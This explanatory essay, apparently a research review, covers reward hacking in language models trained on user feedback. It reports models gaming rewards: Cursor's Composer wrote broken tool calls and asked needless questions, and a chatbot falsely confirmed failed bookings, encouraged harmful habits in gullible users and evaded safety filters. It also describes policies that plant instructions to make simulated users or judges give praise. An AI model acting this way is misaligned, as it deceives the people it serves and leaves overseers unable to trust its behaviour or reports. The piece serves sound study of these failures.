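A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but on only 57.2% of the comparisons collected in October. Guessing would give 50%.

Version 12 also used far more emoji than earlier versions, and the developers cut them back afterwards. But emoji use had already surged in version 11, one of the most successful versions, so emoji alone can't explain version 12's failure.

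It is not certain that version 12 failed because of user reactions. The main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences, and models that predicted users' behaviour were secondary. *CharacterFlywheel* never states that version 12 trained directly on those predictions, though it cites the failure as one reason not to train on them directly. In a small study, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of another message from the user both tended to rise from version 7 to version 12, so a developer who relied on them would probably have had no warning of the failure.

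The other reasons are biases the developers found in their reward models, which predict user reactions. Two are the biases towards farewells and long answers mentioned earlier. Another arises because some uses get far more positive reactions than others. The ratio of good to bad reactions differs between romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so a reward model can predict reactions from the type of activity rather than the quality of the reply. Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

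These last two biases don't help a policy much when training compares replies to the same prompt, but they can matter when a developer chooses training data across conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* uses rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a logged conversation, a reward model picks the best, and the developers keep that reply for training if it scores above a threshold. If the reward model scored cheerful conversations higher, more of them would pass the threshold. The developers had a related problem when they chose conversations by average score, which gave them four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

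They kept two user reactions for ranking candidate replies, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user writes again within ten minutes. These should conflict on goodbyes, which attract thumbs-up but tend to end the conversation.

Ranking alone does not make this kind of training safe. Meta's experiment with hearts also used ranking, training the model on the best of four replies, and the model still learned to say goodbye. The later design was probably safer because user reactions carried much less weight than annotators' preferences, and because the developers checked each version on live users before building the next.

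Another Meta experiment shows that a habit can grow even when it is hidden from the reward model. The developers deleted all emoji from replies before scoring them, so emoji could not directly earn reward. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The developers explain that the model imitates the style of earlier turns and that training amplifies the imitation. The repeated goodbyes in Meta's other experiment may partly have the same cause, because each one followed a conversation that already contained goodbyes. If so, a detector that ignored requests for thanks might not stop those requests from spreading once they were common in the logs.

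### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

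The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked good when tested separately. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

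Adding a reward can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. Meta's researchers kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 in all three versions, but as they raised the weight on hearts, helpfulness fell from 70% to 54% of the total weight. OpenAI has not published its weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether the effect was similar in size there.

The evidence that thumbs data caused the sycophancy is weaker than retellings of the episode often suggest. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated its effect. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, but also described thumbs data as a regular part of how the company shapes its models. So either the amount of thumbs data or its combination with the other changes must have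 been different this time.

OpenAI's tests failed largely because of user feedback. The model did well on automated tests of its skills and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they were mostly concerned with its tone and style. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI chose to trust their reactions over the testers' impressions.

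Those trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other measures. The company had therefore trained the model partly to get good thumbs ratings, then took good ratings as evidence that the training had worked. A model that has learned to please will pass such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The trials also include side-by-side comparisons and usage figures, which are less directly tied to the reward, but people can prefer flattery there too.

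OpenAI's model was sycophantic. It did not ask anyone for a thumbs-up, and OpenAI does not describe anything like Meta's goodbyes. Sycophancy can be harder to spot than a stock phrase because it looks different in every conversation, so a developer can't find it by counting a word.

### Cursor's model learns to avoid bad feedback

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a much faster loop at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its coding model, Composer, edits files and runs commands for programmers. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

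The speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make over-optimisation more likely, and *CharacterFlywheel* offers some support. In that paper, depth of engagement was 10.6% higher when the model was trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations than when it was trained on prompts from earlier versions.

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad feedback. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example with a broken tool call. Composer began to write broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

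A model can learn to make broken calls even when developers discard those examples from training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a hard task pleases the user 20% of the time, for a reward of +1, and displeases them 80% of the time, for −1. The average reward is −0.6, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so the others become more likely, including the broken call, even though no update has ever rewarded it. On easy tasks, honest attempts usually succeed, so training makes them more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

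The second habit was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user to clarify the request when an edit was risky. Cursor does want questions when a request is unclear, but its reward function never discouraged asking too many. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. It hasn't published the details of the change.

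Meta's model, by contrast, learned to ask fewer questions, probably because the two companies recorded different reactions. A heart could only raise the score of Meta's model, so asking a question before answering meant missing a chance to earn one. At Cursor, an edit could also lower the score, so asking a question instead was safe. Neither reward measured whether the user's request needed clarifying.

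Only the needless questions changed what users had to react to, because they left users with no edit to judge. The broken calls exploited a rule in Cursor's data processing, and would have done so however users felt about those calls.

### Do real users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any step between the user's action and the reward. But they also argue that it makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

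That condition fails in feedback gaming. In Meta's test, real people used all three versions, and the one with the most obvious hack got the most hearts. A user who found the goodbyes irritating affected the heart count only by not giving a heart, and 999 out of 1,000 replies get no heart anyway. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting how often a word occurred.

Cursor's two examples also give its argument limited support. Users who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance could not correct the model because the company was discarding those examples. Engineers noticed the needless questions because they were tracking how often Composer edited code. In both cases, a person had to notice the problem and change the reward.

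Version 12 of *CharacterFlywheel* supports the argument better. A reward model preferred that version by a wide margin, but people did not engage with it more during a week of real use. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. The flattering model looked good in a small trial with users, but within two days of the full release, early usage and users' comments had helped convince the company that it was not good.

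Real users' reactions are a good way to detect a policy that has exploited a flaw in the reward model, because users don't react as well as the reward model predicted. They are much less reliable when the policy has learned to elicit praise from users without earning it. Users then react as predicted, so developers need a different measure to detect the problem.

Cursor may have such measures. In a live test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Users have more reason to be careful about keeping an edit than about tapping a heart, since bad code causes trouble later. But Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, so these measures may overlap with what it rewarded in training. Cursor also describes two problems it solved, but we can't tell from its own account how many it missed.

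A model that asked for praise would probably do well in a test like Meta's, because users so rarely give hearts unprompted. Suppose a model asked for a heart in 1% of its replies and 3% of those users gave one. That would add 300 hearts per million replies, slightly more than the 280 by which the aggressive version beat the baseline. The heart count would rise by 30%, even though 99% of the replies would be unchanged.

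## What if the praise comes from another model that can be given instructions?

A policy can elicit praise more reliably from another language model than from a person. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and the model playing the user has the policy's reply in its prompt. If the reply includes a line asking for thanks, the model may follow that line as an instruction, while a person may ignore it or comply out of politeness.

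### Why a model is easier to steer than a person

If a language model with weights φ plays the user, the chance U of reaction m to reply y in conversation x is

$$U(m \mid x, y) = p_\phi(m \mid s, x, y)$$

where s is the developer's instructions to the simulated user, such as "You are a customer whose printer won't print." The instructions and the reply enter the model as parts of one text. Labels usually mark who wrote which part, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but this is a learned habit, not a barrier. An instruction in y can change m in much the same way as an instruction in s.

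People also have reasons to judge an answer on its merits. Unlike a simulated user, the woman with the dense bread wants a better loaf. People differ from one another too, so a line that charms one may annoy another. A simulator is often the same model in every conversation, so a line that works on it once will probably work thousands of times.

The invented example with four kinds of reply shows how much this could matter. Suppose a simulated user reacts as people did in that example, except that it always writes thanks when asked. With β = 0.2, the formula gives these shares:

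| Reply | Starting share | Trained on people | Trained on the obedient simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 90% | 90.2% | 32.7% |
| Good answer plus request | 1% | 2.7% | 32.7% |
| Poor answer plus request | 1% | 1.7% | 32.7% |
| Poor answer | 8% | 5.4% | 1.9% |

Poor answers rise from 9% of replies to 35%, whereas training on people reduced them to 7%. A request now earns the full reward after any answer, so replies that contain a request become more common equally fast whether their answers are good or poor. At β = 0.05, almost every reply would contain a request and half the answers would be poor. A real simulator would probably comply with requests less often than this one.

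### A simulated user's closing message

In the first arrangement, a simulated user talks with the policy, and a detector checks the user's final message for satisfaction. The simulator rereads the conversation before writing each message, so anything the policy has written can affect the final one.

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem they call user-simulator hacking. They trained agents on tasks such as changing an order or booking a trip, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. A program set the reward by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the one a correct solution would leave, so praise from the customer did not affect it. But the agent's success still depended partly on what the simulated customer told it and when.

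In one experiment, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice and varied only the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Sampling at temperature T raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1.0, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.1, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely, so the simulator responds in nearly the same way each time in the same situation.

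The agent trained with the predictable simulator earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On the retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout. The agent trained at T = 1.0 earned lower rewards during training, but with GPT-4.1 its score held steady or improved, and eventually passed the first agent's.

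Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first agent had found phrasings that led DeepSeek-V3.2 to give extra hints or convenient answers. The curves fit this explanation, but they also fit a more ordinary one, in which the agent overfitted to the simulator without influencing it. The agent may have grown used to how DeepSeek-V3.2 words its requests, and then misread a customer who worded them differently.

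*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct route to reward, in which the policy gets the correct answer from the simulator and repeats it. In the paper's training set-up, the simulator's prompt contains the correct answer, and the policy earns reward when its final reply matches that answer. Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that models simply prompted to act as users often accepted wrong answers or revealed the right one too early. So checking replies against a correct answer helps only if the policy can't get that answer from the simulator. The simulator in *LOGIGEN* can reveal less, because its prompt describes the customer's goals but not the target database.

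### A judge that reads the reply

A judge model's prompt usually contains the developer's criteria, the conversation and the reply, and the model outputs a score. Here the policy's text reaches the scorer directly rather than through a simulated user. This can happen even when the users are human, as it does with the graders used by Peng and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model judged each prediction by comparing it with what the person had really said. It gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

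The judge's marks rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 for a version of the model that wrote out its reasoning first. But the predictions got worse. The average log-probability that the model gave to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 for the version with reasoning. Two people also compared 100 of each model's predictions with the real replies, without being told which was which. The original model's predictions won 36.5% of the time, and the two judge-trained models' never did.

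The policies had learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation, ask needless questions, offer several alternative replies at once and repeat recent turns word for word. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that was too expensive to use as the judge in training. The judge overrated these features, but none of them is an instruction to give a high mark.

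Two precautions failed to prevent this. First, the judge was given the real human reply for comparison, similar to the database check in *LOGIGEN*. But the comparison was made by a language model instead of a program, so the policy could exploit the judge's mistakes. Second, Gandhi and colleagues checked the judge before training. On the two criteria they chose, its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores correlated above 0.5 with people's. A check done before training doesn't cover the stranger replies that the policy later learns to produce.

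Would it be safer for the simulated user to do the judging? In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulators that write a private assessment, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each message to the assistant. They then trained a small assistant either on these ratings or on scores from a larger outside judge. The table shows the share of requirements the trained assistants met on a separate set of tasks, as graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before training, the assistant met 28.8%.

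| Simulated user | Reward from outside judge | Reward from its own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to act as a user | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| Trained on real conversations | 41.1% | 41.4% |

Training on the simulator's own ratings worked as well as training on the judge's marks and took less than half the computation. The small differences in favour of the simulator's ratings are about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same assistant (standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.0 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ratings that the trained simulator learned from, so shared preferences could explain part of that simulator's small lead.

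When the reward is a private rating instead of a closing message, a policy gains nothing by eliciting only a polite thank-you, because the simulator can write one and still rate the reply 2 out of 5. But the same model produces the message and the rating with the policy's text in its prompt, so an instruction in that text could affect the rating too. An outside judge has the same weakness. The large gains on the separate tasks suggest that neither reward badly misdirected the assistant, but Naous and colleagues were comparing how useful the rewards were for training, not how well they withstood manipulation.

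### A policy that writes prompts

In the third arrangement, the policy writes a prompt, a separate task model produces an output from it, and that output determines the policy's reward.

Suppose a help desk wants a policy that writes repair guides. The policy puts a guide into a prompt, and a task model plays a customer who follows it and reports how it went. A detector scores the report 1 if it contains "Thank you, that solved it" and 0 otherwise. A sound guide to a printer fault covers the cable, the paper tray and the driver, and might produce the sentence 60% of the time. A much shorter prompt with no guide in it, "Write: Thank you, that solved it", produces the sentence almost every time.

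The short prompt also has an advantage during training. Advice about paper trays raises the reward only for some printer faults, but the instruction to write the sentence works equally well for printers, routers and door locks, so nearly every batch of examples reinforces that instruction. The task model has not made a mistake, because it followed its prompt.

The incentive disappears if the developer checks the repair instead of the report. For example, if the task model operated a simulated printer and a program checked whether a page came out, telling the other model to write the sentence would earn no reward.

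Published systems of this kind mostly reward correct answers. Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025), in *PRL*, trained a model to write prompts for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Apart from a reward for the layout of the policy's own output, the reward for each answer on such tasks is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{alignment}}$$

The first term is 1 if the task model's answer is one of the allowed labels, and the second is 1 if the label is correct. A prompt can earn the first term just by telling the model what to answer. For example, "Always answer positive" would earn it every time. If half the reviews are positive, this prompt would also earn the second term half the time, for an average of 1.5 points out of 2, even though it doesn't help the model classify reviews.

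The second term rewards better prompts. The policy writes one prompt for many reviews, and the correct label varies between reviews, so no fixed answer can be right for all of them. Batorski and colleagues obtained prompts that reached 96% accuracy on one set of reviews, which corresponds to about 1.96 points. They also chose their final prompts by accuracy alone, so a prompt that earned only the format reward would not have been chosen. Summaries get no format reward, and their score depends on how many words and phrases they share with a reference summary.

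Their prompts contain explicit instructions, such as "Output only positive or negative." The format reward exists to encourage these instructions, which make the task model's answers easier to use. An instruction to write "Thank you, that solved it" works in the same way, but in that case the detector checks only for those words.

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, give the prompt writer more information. It receives ten questions that the task model has attempted, along with the task model's reasoning, its answers and the correct answers. It then writes one prompt, and its reward is the task model's accuracy on the same ten questions when using that prompt. A program marks the answers. On one set of reasoning problems, it looks for a last line of the form "The answer is X." Telling the task model to write that line helps, but the line scores only if X is right.

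The prompt writer has already seen the ten correct answers, which is a weakness of this setup. It could copy them into the prompt and earn close to the full reward without improving the task model, because the program that marks the answers doesn't check for copying. The training reward alone therefore can't rule out copying. The final tests use other questions, on which the copied answers are useless. In those tests, the trained prompt writer raised accuracy over a plain prompt by 12 to 41 percentage points on three benchmarks, so copying can't be the main thing it learned.

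Singhal and colleagues hope to extend the method to open-ended tasks by using a judge model to grade the outputs. The policy's prompt would then influence the output the judge reads, and there would be no fixed answer for a program to check.

### Overfitting or obedience?

A policy that tells a simulated user to write thanks would probably work on several models, because most chat models follow instructions. By contrast, the habits that the agent in *LOGIGEN* learned from the predictable DeepSeek-V3.2 failed with GPT-4.1, and the tricks that Gandhi and colleagues found worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Both results point to overfitting, in which a policy adapts to the quirks of one simulator or judge. Neither experiment reports a policy that told the other model what to write or what mark to give. The hints that Zeng and colleagues suspect would come closer, since a policy may have to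 ask for them, but asking for a hint is different from telling the model to give praise.

This difference matters for the remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, which is to make the simulated users more varied. Suppose a developer trains with ten different simulators in equal shares. A habit that exploits a quirk of one of them might raise the reward by 0.30 with that simulator and lower it by 0.05 with each of the other nine. Its average effect is

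$$\tfrac{1}{10}(0.30) - \tfrac{9}{10}(0.05) = -0.015$$

so training discourages it. An instruction that raises the reward by 0.30 with all ten keeps its full advantage. Testing the policy with an unfamiliar simulator has the same blind spot, because a policy that had learned to give orders might do well there too.

Zeng and colleagues varied the simulated users only by raising the temperature, which they call a first step. They also suggest using different underlying models, giving the simulated users different personalities, and having them interrupt or behave imperfectly. A higher temperature makes the simulator's wording less predictable, but a clear instruction still works if the simulator follows it 99% of the time at T = 1.0.

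Another approach is to make the simulator more like a person. Wang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on real conversations, so that it would learn to be stubborn and to stick to its goal, and they report better policies as a result. They also derived a limit on how far a policy's average total reward in simulation, J_sim, can differ from its reward with real users, J_real. For a conversation of H turns,

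$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward per turn and δ_i measures how much the simulator's reactions differ from people's at turn i. If the error δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten, because an early mistake can change everything that follows. This is a worst case, and the actual gap can be much smaller.

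The error δ_i also depends on the policy, because it is an average over the conversations that this policy would have with real users. Training can move the policy towards conversations in which the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour. If requests for thanks are rare in ordinary logs, a simulator could match people closely on those logs and still obey every such request. A developer would have to test the simulator's response to these requests separately.

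Making the simulator more realistic wouldn't fully solve the problem, either. Real people sometimes give thanks when asked, and a perfectly realistic simulator would do so equally often. A policy trained against it would learn to ask for praise, just as it would if trained on people.

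## Can a model learn to target users who are easily won over?

A model can learn to do this in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users. Two percent of these users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged habits such as drug use or theft. The chatbot learned to encourage such habits in these users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

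### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and a second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

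The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is what a thumbs button provides. The ratings behind the labels were finer than real thumbs. If p(k) is the probability that the rating model gives to the score k, the reward for a reply is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

so a reply earns more even if it makes a high score only slightly more likely. The researchers would have preferred to ask for thumbs directly, but language models proved very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as people do.

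Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. No training run repeated a situation, so the model being trained could not succeed by memorising them. In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour.

| Setting | What the user rewards | What the model learned | Average rating before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | approval of a harmful habit | to encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
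| Booking assistance | not hearing about an error | to claim success or discourage booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | feeling good after taking a risk | to play down the risk | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | agreement | to agree with even extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the original model rarely behaved that way and training can reinforce only what a model already produces. They suggest that KTO picks up small differences between harmless replies and builds on them. A simpler method that learns only from the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

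The reward is least direct in the action-advice scenario, where a simulated user is unsure whether to do something risky. GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the model's reply. If the user does, the simulation has them enjoy it, and a happy user rates the rest of the conversation more highly. In one example, a transplant patient asks about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The trained model tells them to trust their gut, the patient skips the dose and reports feeling free, and the model celebrates with them. The model elicits praise here by changing what the user does outside the conversation.

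### A booking that fails

In one booking conversation, a user wants a pass for a film festival but worries that the subtitles will be tiring. The assistant gets the details it needs from the user and calls the booking tool. The tool always fails in this setting, and the user can't see the error message.

The original model mentioned a slight technical issue and offered to try again. Replies like this got poor ratings. The rating model's instructions, which appear in an earlier preprint of the same title by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), include the line "The user doesn't like errors." Replies that left out the error scored better, so each round of training made them more common. The trained model told the user that it had found the festival's details and quoted a made-up price of $50 for a weekend pass. In another conversation, it confirmed an anniversary dinner reservation that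 nobody had made.

The model also learned two ways to avoid admitting the error without lying outright. It could keep asking for details as if the tool had never run, or it could talk the user out of booking, which removed the need to mention the failure.

The set-up made these habits easier to learn. The assistant's instructions said that users would not know about an error unless the assistant told them. Several of the published opening messages also contain a doubt the model could use, such as whether a ballet will be slow or whether parents will dislike rap. But the instructions also told the assistant not to give ticket details unless a tool call had succeeded, so the model that quoted the price broke an explicit rule.

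The simulated users never get to the restaurant and find they have no table. Real users would, and some would complain, but they might already have given a thumbs-up.

### Two users in a hundred

A false confirmation can fool any user, because users don't see the tool call. But many people struggling with an addiction would not thank a chatbot for encouraging it, so for therapy talk the researchers divided users into "gameable" ones, who reward harmful encouragement, and "non-gameable" ones, who reward appropriate advice. In conversations about overspending, for example, the researchers told the rating model that a gameable user wanted approval for overspending and a non-gameable user wanted advice against it.

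The chatbot received a short profile of the user but not these instructions. The profile was like the notes that a chatbot with a memory might keep. Claude wrote the profiles so that gameable users seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others seemed independent.

After training the model with 2% gameable users, the researchers gave it two nearly identical profiles of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. In one, he was open to feedback about his anger, and the model offered to help him find its causes. In the other, he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, and the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

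The average ratings show why this policy pays. The last column weights the two groups at 2% and 98%.

| Model | Gameable users | Non-gameable users | Average with 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

The model gets the highest reward by giving each group the replies that group rates highest. Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating, because 98% of users would give very low ratings. If the model gave everyone good advice, it would miss the higher ratings available from the other 2%.

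Targeting contributes little to the average rating. Ratings from gameable users rose by 2.20 points, but these users are only 2% of the total, so this adds 0.04 to the average. Higher ratings from everyone else add 0.34. A developer watching the average would see the model improve, and almost all of the improvement would come from users it treated well.

### How clear does the sign have to be?

Let g be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see about them. If the first two rows of the table stand for good advice and harmful encouragement, encouragement pays when

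$$8.61\,g + 1.42\,(1-g) \;>\; 4.30\,g + 6.79\,(1-g)$$

which holds when g is above about 0.55. The model doesn't have to calculate g, because training adjusts its replies to whatever signs go with good ratings.

If a profile reliably identifies gameable users, g (the probability that a user is gameable) is close to 1 for those users, however rare they are. If 2% of users are gameable and nothing in their profiles sets them apart, g is just 0.02, and the model gets more reward by giving everyone good advice. By Bayes' rule, a less reliable sign would then have to be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise g above 0.55. If half of users are gameable, 1.25 times as common is enough.

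Williams and colleagues also made half the users gameable and changed the signs that distinguished them from the others. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target users faster than it had from signs of gullibility. It also learned quickly without profiles when the users' first messages differed clearly. When the messages differed only subtly, it had trouble distinguishing the users after one message but did better after a second. When both groups sent identical first messages and differed only in their later replies, the trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

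These experiments show that the sign doesn't have to be related to vulnerability, but they don't show that a model can find 2% of users from subtle signs, because a weak sign is far more useful when 50% of users are gameable. Williams and colleagues expect the rate of harmful replies to depend on the share of gameable users when the model can't reliably tell them apart from other users.

The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which has the same title as the paper, argues that the number of gameable users in the training data may matter more than their share. It gives the analogy that a language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

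A model could learn to ask for thanks in the same selective way. If requests annoy most users enough that they complain, asking everyone lowers the reward. But a model that recognises the few users who comply can ask only them. A developer who reads a random sample of conversations will then rarely see these requests.

### What the model wrote in its scratchpad

The researchers told a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the user's profile included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill them. The model still tended to recommend the drug, and advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. In rare cases, it wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses.

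The model had no scratchpad during training, so the reward never acted on this reasoning directly. The researchers call the effect "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, so we can't tell from these notes whether it intended to manipulate anyone. This is a practical problem for developers because a reviewer who looks for stated bad intentions will find few.

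### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round of training. They used PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the remedy did little overall, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. One likely reason is that a model can largely satisfy both kinds of training by giving safe replies to the prompts in the safety data and harmful ones to users whose profiles suggest they will reward such replies.

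The second remedy was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations that were due to enter training and rejected those it considered harmful. The researchers tried four versions:

- a short general instruction to identify harmful replies;
- a long list of principles, similar to the "constitutions" that some developers write for their models;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a conversation rejected above 2;
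- the short instruction again, but with rejected conversations used as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often reduced harm, and did so more than safety data, but no version was clearly best. The benefits of the harm score and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll said that harm fell somewhat in therapy talk and by a fairly small amount in booking assistance.

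In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much milder than the model's usual output, but the model still became harmful. According to the blog post, the filter's judge eventually rejected almost every therapy conversation. The researchers think the model learned from differences among the accepted replies. If a reply that declines to lecture a smoker gets a better rating than one that urges him to quit, training favours the first, and the model can go further in that direction until it gives replies the judge would reject. One model trained with a filter told a truck driver that smoking was a necessity for his job.

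This explanation implies that removing every harmful example from the training data may not be enough if users consistently prefer the harmless examples that are slightly closer to harmful. In these two settings, the same judge would still be useful for blocking replies before they reach users, since it could recognise the extreme replies.

The judge often failed to recognise the harm in booking assistance and action advice. It could see the failed tool call, and its instructions for booking gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the model from learning to claim that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the film festival example, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. The user is less likely to discover that anything went wrong than if the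 model had lied.

Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole. A filter removes one behaviour, but the reward for avoiding the error remains, so the model learns another behaviour that the filter does not catch. When a listener asked whether developers could identify gameable users and exclude them from training, Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the traits that made users gameable sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning. Excluding users would not help with booking, where every user is gameable.

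### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models, and higher scores are worse in all of them. The first measures how far a model's accuracy shifts when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of writing or mathematics changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third counts how many prompts lead to at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts.

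| Model | Hinted answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

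The tests detected a modest change in the models that had learned to please every therapy or political user. But the model that targeted 2% of users looked no worse than the original, and the one that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before. The most misleading result came from the model trained on safety data, which scored better than the original on all three tests even though it still encouraged harmful habits in therapy conversations.

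The harmful habits spread beyond the settings where the models had learned them. The model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings, raising its average booking rating from 2.91 to 7.68 without any training on bookings. The tests probably missed such habits because they never included the relevant situation, such as a failed tool call or a user who seems dependent on the chatbot.

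A reader of the blog post suggested running the tests with the profile of a user who is easily won over in the prompt. One of the researchers expected this to reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. But a developer has to know which user traits to include in the profile, and if the model had learned to respond to a favourite colour, few people would think to test for it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test before the GPT-4o rollback. Such a test would help detect a model that flatters everyone, but these results suggest it could miss a model that flatters only some users.

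### Would real users react like this?

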